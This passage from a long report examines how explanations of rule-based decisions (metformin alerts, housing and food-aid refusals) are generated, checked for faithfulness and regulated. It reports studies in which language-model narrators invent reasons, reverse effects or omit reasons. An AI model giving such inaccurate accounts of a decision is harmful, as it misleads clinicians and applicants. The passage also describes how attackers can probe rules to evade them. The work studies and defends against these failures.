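Rules depend on many details that other departments can change without warning. If the drug code for amiodarone changes from 40 to 7099, a rule that checks for the old code will fail, but a model that reads the word "amiodarone" in the patient's record won't fail for that reason. A hospital with a hybrid system must both maintain the rules and re-test the model that reads the record. A few rules based on a stable drug label probably need little extra upkeep, but a hospital with thousands of rules would need a permanent team to maintain them.

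## How explanations are produced from a decision record

A clinician who reads "do not start metformin" will usually want to know why. The decision record contains the reasons, the eGFR of 27 and the rule that fired, but few clinicians want to read a table of facts and rule numbers. Engineers have been turning such records into English since the early 1970s, and have mainly disagreed about how closely the English should follow the rules.

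### Printing the rules in English

MYCIN's explanations started as a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that displayed the rule the program was working on, written in the programming language LISP. The team realised at its weekly meetings that physicians could use the command too if the rule appeared in English. Randall Davis later replaced RULE with WHY, which explained why MYCIN had requested a piece of information, and added HOW, which explained how it had reached a conclusion.

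*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN translated its rules into English. The team built every rule from a library of 60 basic functions, each of which had an English template with blanks. MYCIN filled the blanks with the terms in the rule, so the condition `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)` became "The gram stain of the organism is gramneg". Because MYCIN generated the English from the code, the two stayed consistent and nobody had to write a description for each new rule.

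MYCIN also kept a history tree, an early form of decision record. For each goal, the tree held the questions MYCIN had asked and the rules it had tried. If a rule had failed, the tree recorded why, so MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion.

In one sample consultation, MYCIN prompts the physician to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN prints the rule that uses the answer, listing first the conditions it has already established. A second WHY shows the rule that uses the first rule's conclusion. HOW shows where a conclusion came from. When the physician asks how MYCIN determined whether the organism needs oxygen, it identifies the rule it used. When the physician asks about the gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the physician answered.

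An engine that ran the metformin rules backwards could do the same. If the clinician typed WHY when prompted for the eGFR, the engine would print N2, the rule against starting metformin when the eGFR is below 30.

### What a correct rule leaves out

William Clancey discovered the limits of this method when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. One rule barred prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to patients under 8. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalled that he knew what every word in the rule meant but did not understand why the rule was correct.

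Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* explains the reasoning behind MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children. Doctors avoid the drug at that age because it binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN couldn't include these reasons in its explanations because it didn't need them to apply the rule. Physicians often couldn't justify the rules they followed either, or did so slowly and tentatively.

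The reason for a rule matters most when someone is considering an exception. A doctor who knows that the age limit is there to prevent stained teeth might accept that risk to save a child's life, but couldn't make that judgment from the age limit alone.

Deciding how much of the reason to include is hard. A full account of the tetracycline rule soon gets into the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey proposed stopping once the explanation reaches something the reader already understands. Most readers, for example, don't need to be told why stained teeth are bad.

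MYCIN couldn't explain the order of its work either. It tried the rules for a goal in the order people had entered them, so when it considered one kind of meningitis before another, the reason was often that the first one's rule had a lower number.

Like the tetracycline rule, N2 omits the reason behind it. It contains the threshold of 30 but not the fact that the threshold is there to prevent lactic acidosis.

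### Saving the reasons while building the program

The simplest remedy is to write a reason beside each rule. Swartout calls this canned text in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* and points out that programmers can change the code without changing the text. If a hospital lowered the limit in N3 from 45 to 40 but forgot to update the text, the explanation would give clinicians the wrong limit.

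Translating the code avoids this problem but can produce a confusing explanation. Swartout's example is the Digitalis Advisor, a program that helped doctors set the dose of a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. Its explanation of how it had checked a patient's thyroid function described adding the condition to one internal list, removing it from another and setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, but never plainly stated that the program was going to reduce the dose.

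Swartout's solution, XPLAIN, wrote the advisor's code itself and kept a record of why each step was there. It started with two kinds of knowledge:

- **Facts about the body and the drug.** For example, low potassium and high doses of digitalis can each lead to a dangerous heart rhythm.
- **General principles of treatment.** For example, if a finding makes a drug more dangerous, check for it and reduce the dose when it is present.

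XPLAIN matched the principle to the fact about potassium, wrote a step that checked the patient's potassium, and saved the link between them. When the finished program asked for the potassium level and the user typed "why", it followed the link to explain how low potassium could disturb the heart rhythm, and said it would therefore reduce the dose. When it next asked about calcium, it gave a shorter explanation that noted the similarity to potassium.

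This took a lot of preparation because someone had to encode the facts and principles before XPLAIN could write anything. A hospital could get part of the benefit by storing an approved reason and its source with each rule. For N2, the reason might be "Poor kidney function raises the risk of lactic acidosis with metformin". This is canned text again, so the hospital should give the reason and the rule a single version number and require reviewers to check both whenever either changes.

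### Explanations that depart from the trace

Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, argued that most explanations of the time were little more than a trace of the system's steps, so they suited the engineers who maintained the system better than the people who used it. They proposed having a separate process build the explanation. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, described this process as finding plausible connections between parts of the system's reasoning. The process can also add information the system never used.

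Wick took human experts as an example to follow. Experts don't remember every step they took to solve a problem, so when someone asks for an explanation, they combine what they remember with other knowledge, such as what they have read in textbooks. Wick suggests that this freedom may be part of why people explain things well.

A reconstructed explanation could leave out the Digitalis Advisor's lists and say only that the program reduced the dose because of the patient's thyroid. Wick went further and suggested that if a system's method was too complicated for the user, the explainer could substitute a more understandable one. The user would then read a good argument that the system had not used to reach its conclusion.

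A reconstructed explanation could hide a mistake. If a hospital forgot to remove its old creatinine rule, that rule might block metformin for a patient whose eGFR is 50. A reconstructed explanation might give poor kidney function as the reason, and the clinician would probably accept it. A trace would have shown the outdated rule. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, proposed judging an explanation by whether it lets the user act on or refute the conclusion. The reconstructed explanation fails this test because the clinician would be trying to refute an argument the system didn't use.

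The same choice arises when a language model writes the explanation, and reconstruction becomes much easier. Wick and Thompson needed a separate problem-solving program, but a language model already contains a lot of medical knowledge and can write a plausible link between almost any facts and any conclusion. It could add the reason that N2 leaves out or invent one.

### Three ways to explain a metformin refusal

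Suppose the patient is 74, has type 2 diabetes and has never taken metformin. The eGFR was 27 on 1 December 2026, and the clinician ordered metformin on 4 December. As before, P1 and N2 both fired, and N2 determined the outcome. The table shows invented examples of what a clinician might read.

| Method | What the narrator receives | Sample text |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | Nothing, because ordinary code fills in the blanks | "Do not start metformin. The eGFR was 27 on 1 December 2026. Rule N2 prohibits starting metformin when the eGFR is below 30." |
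| Template that a model rewords | The finished template text | "This patient should not start metformin, because the eGFR of 27 on 1 December 2026 is below the limit of 30 (rule N2)." |
| Free generation | The outcome alone | "Metformin is unsuitable for this patient because of a history of liver disease." |
| Free generation | The outcome and the rules that fired | "The patient has type 2 diabetes, but an eGFR below 30 rules out starting metformin." |
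| Free generation | The full record with sources | "Type 2 diabetes would normally allow metformin, but the eGFR was 27 three days before the order. The drug's label rules it out below 30." |

A fixed template is the safest way to produce an explanation, because it can contain only what its author planned and a hospital can test it with every rule. The code should take the limit of 30 from the rule itself, so that the explanation changes when the rule does. The main drawback is that the prose is stiff, especially when several rules fire at once.

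A model that rewords the template is not given the patient's age or diagnosis, so it has less information from which to make up a false reason. But it can change how strong the instruction is. For example, it can reword "do not start metformin" as "metformin is not recommended", a weaker wording that the label uses for an eGFR between 30 and 45, not for one below 30.

With free generation, the result depends heavily on what the narrator receives. From the outcome alone, it has to guess, and the clinician might waste time looking for a liver disease that the patient doesn't have. From the fired rules, it can give the right reason but not the value or its date, so the clinician has no chance to notice that the engine used an old result. The full record solves this, but it also contains facts that had nothing to do with the refusal. A narrator could use them to write:

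> Metformin should not be started because the patient's age of 74 and eGFR of 27 increase the risk of lactic acidosis.

The sentence reads well and both numbers are correct, but no rule counted the patient's age against metformin. Only rule P1 uses age, and in that rule the patient's age helped to allow the drug.

Lactic acidosis isn't in the rules either, but the part of the sentence about it is true and useful. Clancey found that MYCIN lacked this kind of reason. A hospital that banned everything outside the record would lose it, but letting the narrator draw freely on medical knowledge would also let in the false reason about age.

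### Checking the text claim by claim

Software can catch the false reason before the clinician reads it. First, a language model extracts each claim from the text and puts it in a fixed format. This model should see only the text, because if it also saw the record, it might report what the text should have said. Ordinary code then compares each claim with the record:

| Claim in the sentence | What the record contains | Result |
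|---|---|---|
| The patient should not start metformin | Outcome: do not start | Correct |
| The eGFR is 27 | eGFR: 27 | Correct |
| The eGFR counts against metformin | N2 fired | Correct |
| The age is 74 | Age: 74 | Correct |
| The age counts against metformin | Age helped P1 to fire, which allows metformin | Wrong direction |
| The risk is lactic acidosis | No such fact or condition | Unsupported |

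A check of the numbers alone would have passed this sentence. If the hospital had stored an approved reason with N2, the code could also have checked the claim about lactic acidosis against that reason and might have passed it. The code should also check for omissions, since a text that never mentions N2 could contain only true statements and still leave out the reason for the refusal.

The software then sends the errors back to the narrator, which writes a new version, and the check runs again. After two or three failures, the system should show the fixed template instead.

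The extraction step is the weakest part of this process. If the model misses the claim about age, the code has nothing to compare. The check also can't detect an error in the record itself, such as the old eGFR of 52. A text that passes every check can still mislead through what it emphasises.

### How well the checks work

The measurements come from studies in which a language model narrates the output of a learned model. None of these studies tested a narrator on decisions made entirely by written rules.

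*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) shows why the direction of each effect needs its own check. A language model received the factors behind a credit-risk prediction, with a number for how much each had raised or lowered the risk. Its explanation got three of four checkable claims backwards, stating that the borrower's age, income and plan to use the loan for a venture all increased the risk when they had reduced it. It also left out the size of the loan, which had raised the risk. The explanation gave the correct overall risk level, so a casual reader would probably have accepted it. This is one worked case and does not show how often such errors occur.

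Some systems use a second language model to grade the text. Zytek and colleagues proposed this in 2024, according to *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (Pan, Meng and Suk, 2026). *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes a method closer to the process above, in which a language model extracts the claims and ordinary code compares them.

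The narratives in He and Martens's study explained predictions about subjects such as diabetes, strokes and exam results. A method called SHAP had estimated how much each input raised or lowered each prediction, and the narrative had to describe the four most important inputs. The code checked each input's rank, direction and value. The researchers deliberately started with the worst of four sets, which contained 100 narratives from an older model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both narrator and extractor, the number of unfaithful narratives fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two.

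Also giving the narrator instructions for fixing each error didn't help. After two revisions, 8 or 9 narratives were still unfaithful, although chance could explain a difference that small. Adding an agent that suggested smoother wording made the order of importance less accurate on four of the five datasets. A hospital that edits its explanations for style should therefore run the check after the last edit.

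The final count of three may be slightly too high or too low. The extractor sometimes misread correct narratives as containing errors. The researchers didn't look for unfaithful narratives that passed, because an earlier validation of a similar extractor had found none.

More seriously, the code didn't check the reasons narrators gave for an effect. According to one sample narrative, a student's past failures lowered the chance of passing because they indicate low engagement with education. SHAP measures only the effect of the failures, so the engagement claim came from the language model. Like the claim about lactic acidosis, it could be true, but the check would not have caught it if it were false.

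Pan and colleagues trained a small language model to estimate how much advanced maths courses would improve a student's chance of going to college, and to explain each estimate. Their audit checked that the contributions added up, that every number in the text had a source, and that the factors cited mattered. On national survey data, 98.8% of the explanations passed, and none contained an invented number. In simulations, however, explanations of poor estimates were just as fluent, so readers could not use fluency to judge whether an estimate was right.

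All these checks compare the text with a summary of a learned model, and the summary may be wrong. He and Martens assume that SHAP describes the model correctly. A rule engine's record is a better reference because it lists the rules that fired. But rules can be harder to narrate, because a fact may not always push the decision in the same direction. In the invented spacecraft law, for example, an applicant's age helped only on some missions. It's therefore unclear whether narrators would make more or fewer mistakes with rules.

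### Templates compared with generated reports

The most direct comparison of templates and narrators comes from factories. In *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that tells machine operators when to replace a cutting tool. A neural network estimates the wear from vibrations, and fixed rules turn the estimate into one of three instructions: continue, replace or review now. The narrator must report the instruction unchanged. The researchers gave DeepSeek V4 Flash different amounts of information about 552 cases.

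| What the model received | Result |
|---|---|
| Wear level and confidence only | 228 of 349 readable reports invented reasons or trends |
| Full record with a short prompt | 126 of 552 had every number right, and none included the instruction |
| Full record with a detailed prompt | 550 of 552 passed every check |
| No model (fixed template) | 552 of 552 passed every check |

About two-thirds of the readable reports in the first row contained invented material, which is strong evidence against giving a narrator only the outcome. The failures in the second row are less serious than they look, because the short prompt didn't ask for the instruction and one wrong number out of about 20 was enough to fail a report.

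The detailed prompt specified what the report had to contain and told the model not to add physical causes. It also stated whether each measurement was rising or falling and whether it supported the prediction, so the model didn't have to work out either. A hospital could do the same by labelling each fact in the metformin record as "allows", "prohibits" or "not used".

Chen and colleagues repeated the test with two other models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed in 543 cases and Qwen3.8-Max in 551. Across all three models, there were 12 failures. One was a report with a wrong number, the only false statement in any report, and the other 11 were timeouts or reports in an unreadable format. The checking script detected all 12, so falling back to a template would have covered them, but the researchers didn't test retries or a fallback.

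A hospital therefore has no reason to prefer a narrator to a template on grounds of accuracy, but people may find the narrator's reports more useful. Three machining engineers, each with more than ten years' experience, rated reports on 100 cases without knowing which method had produced them. On a five-point scale, they rated their confidence in making a decision at 2.98 with the basic template and 3.92 with the narrator's report.

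Most of this gain didn't require a language model. The researchers also wrote a better template, which grouped the evidence by whether it supported the prediction, pointed out disagreements and matched the urgency of the wording to the instruction. It scored 3.58 for confidence. Across the four qualities the engineers rated, it closed 59% to 77% of the gap between the basic template and the model. The model still led by 0.21 to 0.43 points.

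That lead would probably be smaller for metformin. The model's advantage seemed to come from relating several pieces of conflicting evidence, but the metformin refusal depends on one number and one rule. A narrator might be more useful for a cancer guideline that combines stage, mutations and earlier treatment.

The template was also faster, taking less than a hundredth of a second per report, while the model took about ten seconds. Ten seconds is acceptable when a machine takes at least 30 seconds between cuts, but it's a long wait for a clinician placing an order. A hospital could show the template immediately and offer the longer explanation on request.

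## Whether a generated explanation tells the reader what the rules did

An explanation can agree with the decision record on every point it mentions and still mislead its reader. Under US federal rules, a family can't enter public housing if its net assets exceed $100,000 or if it owns a home suitable for it to live in. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a test case in which a family breaks both rules. Gemma-4-12B, a small open language model, received the application, the rules and the refusal, and had to explain the decision. It wrote that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the right regulation, but didn't mention the home.

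A family that trusted this explanation might spend months bringing its assets below the limit. When it reapplied, the housing authority would refuse it again because of the home.

### Four standards

An explanation of a rule-based decision can meet or fail four separate standards:

- Every statement in it is true.
- The rule it cites fired.
- It gives all the reasons for the decision.
- Acting on it would change the decision.

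The table applies them to three invented explanations for the same family, whose income is low enough to qualify.

| Explanation | True | Cited rule fired | All reasons given | Acting on it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We can't offer you a home. Your income is below the limit." | Yes | No | No | No |
| "Your assets are over the limit." | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "Your assets are over the limit, and you own a suitable home." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

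A claim-by-claim check can catch a missing reason only if the decision record lists every rule that applied. Some engines stop at the first rule that blocks a request, so their records give only one reason even when other rules would also have blocked it.

A complete explanation is not always useful. An applicant ruled out by their immigration status may get a full and accurate account and still have nothing they can change. Explanations can also be good enough when they leave something out. In Arunkumar's study, 23% of the explanations that gave the person a way to reverse the decision omitted at least one reason.

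### Sufficient reasons and recourse validity

To test whether acting on an explanation would work, software needs an exact definition of a reason. Let $x$ be the facts of a refused application, and let $D$ be the function that turns facts into a decision. A set of facts $S$ is sufficient if the rules refuse every possible application $y$ that has the same values for those facts:

$$D(y) = \text{refuse} \quad \text{for every } y \text{ that agrees with } x \text{ on } S$$

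A sufficient reason is a sufficient set that would no longer force the refusal if any fact were removed. The family has two sufficient reasons, its assets and its home, each containing a single fact. A reason can also contain several facts. When the metformin rules refuse a new patient with an eGFR of 44, the reason is the eGFR together with the fact that the patient doesn't already take the drug.

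Some facts describe what the person is asking for, so changing them doesn't count as a solution. For example, one rule set in the study stops developers from starting software with excessive privileges, but exempts updates to software that is already running. Advice to submit an update instead wouldn't help a developer who needs to start new software.

An explanation has recourse validity if some change to the facts it cites, with the request and all other facts left alone, would reverse the decision. Let $\Delta$ be the cited facts that aren't part of the request. If the request alone doesn't force the refusal, then:

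$$\text{the explanation gives recourse} \iff \Delta \cap R \neq \varnothing \ \text{ for every sufficient reason } R$$

To give the applicant recourse, the explanation must cite at least one changeable fact from every reason that is sufficient for a refusal. If it cites none from one of these reasons, that reason stays in place whatever the applicant does about the cited facts, and the application is still refused. Citing a changeable fact from every reason is also enough to guarantee recourse. If no change to the cited facts would reverse the refusal, the facts that stay the same must be forcing it, so they contain a sufficient reason from which the explanation cites nothing changeable.

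Arunkumar uses an established result in logic to predict where explanations will fail. An explanation that gives only one reason always fails if two of the reasons have no facts in common, but any one reason is enough if they all share a changeable fact. An engineer can work out which case applies from the rules before choosing a narrator.

Recourse validity has two weaknesses as a standard. A letter that listed every fact on the application form would pass, so a tester also has to measure how many of the cited facts were reasons for the decision. The definition also assumes the applicant can change each fact separately, but if the family sold its home, the money from the sale could push its assets further over the limit.

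The standard adds little for the metformin patient with an eGFR of 27. That refusal has only one reason, so any explanation that cites the eGFR passes, even though the patient can't change it at will. The standard would matter more if the hospital added the label's ban on metformin for patients with metabolic acidosis. If a patient had both conditions, a clinician who read only about the eGFR might order a new kidney test, get a result of 50, and then have the prescription refused again because of the acidosis.

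### How 20 models explained refusals

Arunkumar turned seven published rule sets into code. Three determine eligibility for US food assistance (SNAP), public housing and federal student aid, and the other four control what people and programs may do on a computer system. The code simplifies the originals. For example, the SNAP version covers only people who live alone, and each rule set describes an applicant using at most ten facts, each with a short list of possible values.

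The housing family's problem can arise in many cases under these rule sets. In six of the seven, 95% to 100% of the refusals with several reasons had no single reason that was enough to give recourse. In the seventh, the reasons shared a fact about the user's role, so any one of them was enough. Of the 3,108 combinations of facts that lead to a SNAP refusal, 2,176 have two or more reasons. That figure counts each possible combination once, so it doesn't show how often real applicants are refused for several reasons.

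The study used 420 refusals, half with one reason and half with several. Twenty language models received the request, the decision and the text of the rules, and wrote an explanation of two to four sentences for an audit log. Each model did this five times per case, though the larger models explained only the refusals with several reasons. Including variations on the prompt, the models wrote 141,750 explanations. Another language model listed the facts that each explanation gave as reasons, and code then calculated whether changing those facts could reverse the decision.

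That extraction step could have distorted the results, but probably not by much. Arunkumar labelled 200 explanations by hand, and the hand labels led to the same verdict on recourse as the extractor's output in 95% of them. In most of the disagreements, the extractor was too generous. However, the only labeller had also designed the study.

When a refusal had several reasons, the 11 small open models (8 to 21 billion parameters) gave recourse in 23% to 70% of explanations. Four larger open models did so in 44% to 97%, and five commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in 92% to 99%. Switching on or turning up extended reasoning in four open models raised their rates from 40–77% to 89–99%.

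The share fell in every group as the number of reasons rose:

| Reasons for the refusal | Small open models | Open models with extended reasoning | Commercial models | Facts the person must change, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 59% | 97% | 99% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 33% | 92% | 98% | 2.9 |
| 4 or more | 12% | 76% | 84% | 4.5 |

The bottom row covers only 34 refusals, and the commercial models ran at a low reasoning setting. At a higher reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 76% to 93% on those refusals and GPT-6 Luna from 76% to 88%, while the older Claude Haiku 4.5 barely improved. The problem is much bigger for an agency that runs a small model on its own computers, perhaps to keep applicants' data private.

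The small models may do better in practice than they did with the main prompt, which was for a short log note rather than a letter to the applicant. When Arunkumar addressed the explanation to the applicant and removed the length limit, nine of the 11 small models did better, by 14 points on average. Most of the gain came from the extra length.

A narrator also needs the rules in its prompt. Gemma-4-31B, the best open model, gave recourse in 97% of explanations with the rules and 58% without them. On the housing cases, its rate fell from 100% to 15%. Small models were less consistent. Without the rules, one model's recourse rate fell 19 points and another's rose 29, perhaps because a model with no rule to quote lists more facts. All of them cited the real reasons less often without the rules.

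### Why correctness checks miss the problem

For Gemma-3-12B, 88% of explanations cited a rule that had fired, but only 23% gave recourse. For Gemma-4-31B, 80% cited a rule that had fired and 97% gave recourse. A buyer who compared the models only on correctness would choose Gemma-3-12B, even though its explanations usually gave no recourse.

Arunkumar measured how well correctness checks predict whether an explanation gives recourse. A check's score is the chance that it rates a random explanation that gave recourse above a random one that didn't. Ties count as half, so guessing scores 50%. Checking whether the explanation cited a rule that fired scored 93% on small models' explanations of refusals with a single reason. On refusals with several reasons, the same check scored 49% across all 20 models. Two other correctness measures scored 48%.

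The checks worked as intended, since an explanation that names one of three real reasons is correct. But 37% of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one complete reason would still have left the person with a refusal. Counting how many of the reasons an explanation covered was a better guide, at 73%.

Language models that graded the explanations for correctness also tended to miss this problem. Three judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for the truth of their reasons, but these ratings predicted recourse only slightly better than chance (56% to 62%). When Arunkumar prompted the judges to rate whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named, GPT-6 Luna scored 97%, Gemma-4-31B 92% and Qwen3.8-27B only 67%.

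So a good judge, given the right question, can find most of these failures. But the only way to tell the good judges from the poor one was to compare them with the exact calculation. An agency that can run that calculation could apply it directly to the explanations, although it would still need a model to extract the facts they cite.

### Giving the narrator every reason

Arunkumar tried several remedies on three small models. The table shows how often their explanations gave recourse on refusals with several reasons.

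| Prompt | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the refusal | 40% | 23% | 31% |
| Tell the person exactly what would have to change | 34% | 25% | 29% |
| Name every rule that caused the refusal | 79% | 84% | 55% |
| Explain, given the smallest change that would work | 90% | 79% | 58% |
| Explain, given every computed reason | 98% | 99.7% | 87% |

Prompting a model for advice didn't help, because it still had to find the reasons itself. Asking for every rule helped a lot and raised the scores of all 14 open models that had started below 90%. Computing the reasons in code and putting them in the prompt worked best, but Llama-3.1-8B still failed in 13% of cases, so the software should still check the text before sending it.

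These figures overstate how often a person would succeed, because an explanation can name the right fact but suggest the wrong change. In a separate test, code made exactly the changes the three models had recommended. When the prompt told the models to say what would have to change, 25% to 34% of their explanations counted as recourse-valid, but the recommended changes worked in only 17% to 21% of cases. A housing authority could run the same test before sending a letter, by applying the suggested changes to the application and running the rules again.

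It's also unknown whether people would use the fuller explanations well. Arunkumar's study had no human readers and instead used six language models to play the applicant and choose which facts to change. When the explanation gave one reason, the models chose a set of facts that addressed every reason in 1% to 4% of trials. When it gave all the reasons, the rate ranged from 11% to 96% across models, so at least one model usually failed even with the complete list.

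### Computing the reasons

For a small rule set, software can find every sufficient reason by checking every possible combination of facts. For a larger one, a constraint solver could search for them, although some rule sets have very many sufficient reasons.

A much quicker method, the deletion algorithm, finds just one reason. It starts with all the facts and checks them one at a time, dropping each fact if the remaining ones still force the decision. In the housing case, it would drop the family's income, because the refusal doesn't depend on it. It would then drop the assets and keep the home, because the home is enough by itself for a refusal. The result is a correct sufficient reason, but a family that read only this wouldn't learn that its assets also disqualify it.

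*Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a small language model could learn to find an exact sufficient reason for a decision, meaning a set of facts that guarantees the decision and includes none that are unnecessary. The model couldn't see the rules, but it had 30 turns to submit altered requests or check whether a set of facts was sufficient. After training on 2,000 worked examples of the deletion algorithm, a model with 4 billion parameters found an exact sufficient reason in 92% of cases on the rule set it had trained on, but only 48% on three unfamiliar rule sets. Its answers on the unfamiliar sets were still sufficient 94% of the time, so its errors were mostly the inclusion of unnecessary facts. Further training with a reward for exact answers, tried on a weaker version of the model, raised its score only from 53% to 56%, a difference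 that could easily be due to chance.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was right in all 47 cases on the unfamiliar rules when one added sentence told it to drop any unnecessary fact. But the deletion algorithm is always right and needs only one check per fact, so anyone who can run those checks has little reason to use a language model instead.

### Turning a rule into English

Supplying the reasons helps only if the narrator can describe a rule correctly. *Rule2Text* (Shirvani-Mahdavi, Wingfield and colleagues, 2025) tested this on rules that a program had found in a large database of general facts. One rule might be that if a woman is a child's mother, her husband is probably the child's father. Three people rated the descriptions of 100 rules for correctness and clarity.

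The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 4.67 out of 5 for correctness and 4.70 for clarity with a prompt that went through the rule step by step. Correctness was 4.80 for the shortest rules and 4.61 for those with one more element. The study didn't test anything longer, and rules with exceptions to their exceptions would probably be harder to describe. In earlier rounds with GPT-3.5 Turbo, omissions were rare, but roughly one description in five mentioned a person or thing that wasn't in the rule. Language models that rated the same descriptions agreed only weakly to moderately with the human raters.

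These models are now old, and a current one would probably describe a simple eligibility rule without mistakes. Gemini also occasionally added a note that the rule was probably flawed, a subtler problem that may last longer. Those notes may have been right in this study, since the program had inferred the rules from patterns in the data. In a refusal letter, such a note would make the applicant doubt the decision even though the engine had applied the rule exactly as written.

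### Whether different groups get different explanations

A narrator may meet all four standards when explaining one applicant's decision and still give another group worse explanations. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) looked for such differences by having five language models explain 100 cases from each of four datasets. The decisions were refusals of loans, promotions and law school places, and placements in remedial classes. They were based on predictions from learned models, so the results may not fully apply to written rules.

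Some differences arose because a narrator followed its own expectations instead of the information in its prompt. In the promotion data, having one to five years' experience had always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases. It made this error regardless of sex, but the error affected women more often because about half of them had that much experience, compared with a quarter of the men. As a result, the model described the most important factor correctly for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

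Other differences came from the group label itself. When the prompt included an applicant's race, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a disclaimer to 38% of its explanations to non-white law school applicants, and 12% of those to white applicants, that race or gender had played no part in the decision. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the rate fell to 10%. The disclaimers used up space in a 250-word explanation. Explanations to non-white applicants covered 14.7% of the details in their file beyond the three main factors when the prompt gave their race, and 28.0% when it didn't.

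Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, the most expensive models in the study, showed no group differences in factual accuracy. When race, sex and similar facts were also withheld, they showed no significant differences of any kind, although 100 cases per dataset is too few to detect small ones. A hybrid system can similarly withhold facts by sending the narrator only those in the rules that fired. This won't always remove sensitive information, because the housing rules test immigration status and the metformin rules test age.

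### What the law requires

The EU's main ruling on explanations of automated decisions is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from its highest court, the CJEU. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment found she couldn't afford it. When she requested an explanation, the assessment company gave her information showing that her credit standing was very good. This failed the most basic standard for an explanation because it didn't match the decision.

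The court held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, and an agency couldn't comply by printing out its decision record. The court saw the explanation mainly as a way for people to contest a decision. It also suggested that, for a credit score, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which comes close to recourse. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must inform a court or regulator, which weighs the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

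This right covers decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone. An automatic refusal of benefits would usually qualify, but a metformin alert that a clinician can override probably wouldn't. The AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation for some high-risk systems, but it doesn't cover an engine that runs purely on human-written rules.

In the US, a lender that refuses a credit application must give specific reasons under Regulation B, and it can't just refer to its "internal standards or policies", as America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains. The official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9* from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. If one factor, such as a past bankruptcy, leads to automatic refusal, the lender must disclose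 it.

| Standard | EU ruling | US credit rules |
|---|---|---|
| Every statement is true | Required | Required |
| The cited rule fired | Required: the principles "actually applied" | Required: the factors actually considered |
| All reasons given | Relevant information, in a concise form | The principal reasons; more than four are unlikely to help |
| Acting on it works | Not required, but the court suggested something similar might suffice | Not required |

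The advice about four reasons isn't a legal maximum, but a lender that treats it as one could leave an applicant in the same position as the housing family. As Arunkumar notes, a notice can follow this advice and still give no recourse if more than four rules each forbid the loan. The lender also doesn't have to state how a factor counted, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. This would pass the formal test of recourse validity because it names the right fact, but the applicant would have to guess what to do.

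The CFPB, a US regulator, also withdrew a 2022 circular on credit decisions based on complex algorithms on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). Under the circular, a lender couldn't excuse a failure to give reasons by arguing that its technology was too complicated or opaque to understand, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault's summary. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdraws 67 interpretive rules policy statements* (2025) lists a second withdrawn circular, on the sample forms that lenders use for refusals. The bureau said the withdrawals were not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*.

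The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the regulation, which the withdrawals didn't change. A lender that uses a rule engine can meet that duty easily, because its records show which rules fired. The withdrawn circular mattered more for lenders that can't readily get a reason from their models.

### When full disclosure helps people evade a rule

A complete list of reasons can also help someone get around the rules. If a security system stops a program from sending a file partly because of the program's declared purpose, an attacker who learns this can declare a different one. Arunkumar accepts that listing every reason is risky in access control, but argues that it is better on balance for benefits decisions, where an applicant who knows only one reason may lose months of support.

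The difference depends largely on whether anyone verifies the facts. A family can't get into public housing by claiming to have sold its home if the authority checks the property register. The housing rules are also public, so a dishonest applicant could look them up. Withholding the reasons would mainly hurt honest applicants who don't know where to look. The risk is greater where the rule is secret and the fact is easy to change. If a bank told a fraudster that it blocks transfers above a certain amount, the fraudster could send slightly less.

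Hiding the reasons gives limited protection if an attacker can keep trying. In the experiments by Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, a simple program that changed one fact at a time found an exact sufficient reason in 52% of cases after 28 requests, without seeing the rules. A security team would therefore also need to limit and monitor repeated attempts. It could give the requester a general reason and keep the full list for an auditor, much as the EU ruling lets a court or regulator examine a trade secret.

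Hospitals face a mild version of this problem. A busy clinician who learns from an explanation that a particular entry would lift a block may be tempted to make that entry even if it is false. The hospital can safely explain a metformin refusal in full if the eGFR comes straight from the laboratory and the clinician can't edit it.

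## How explanations change what readers decide

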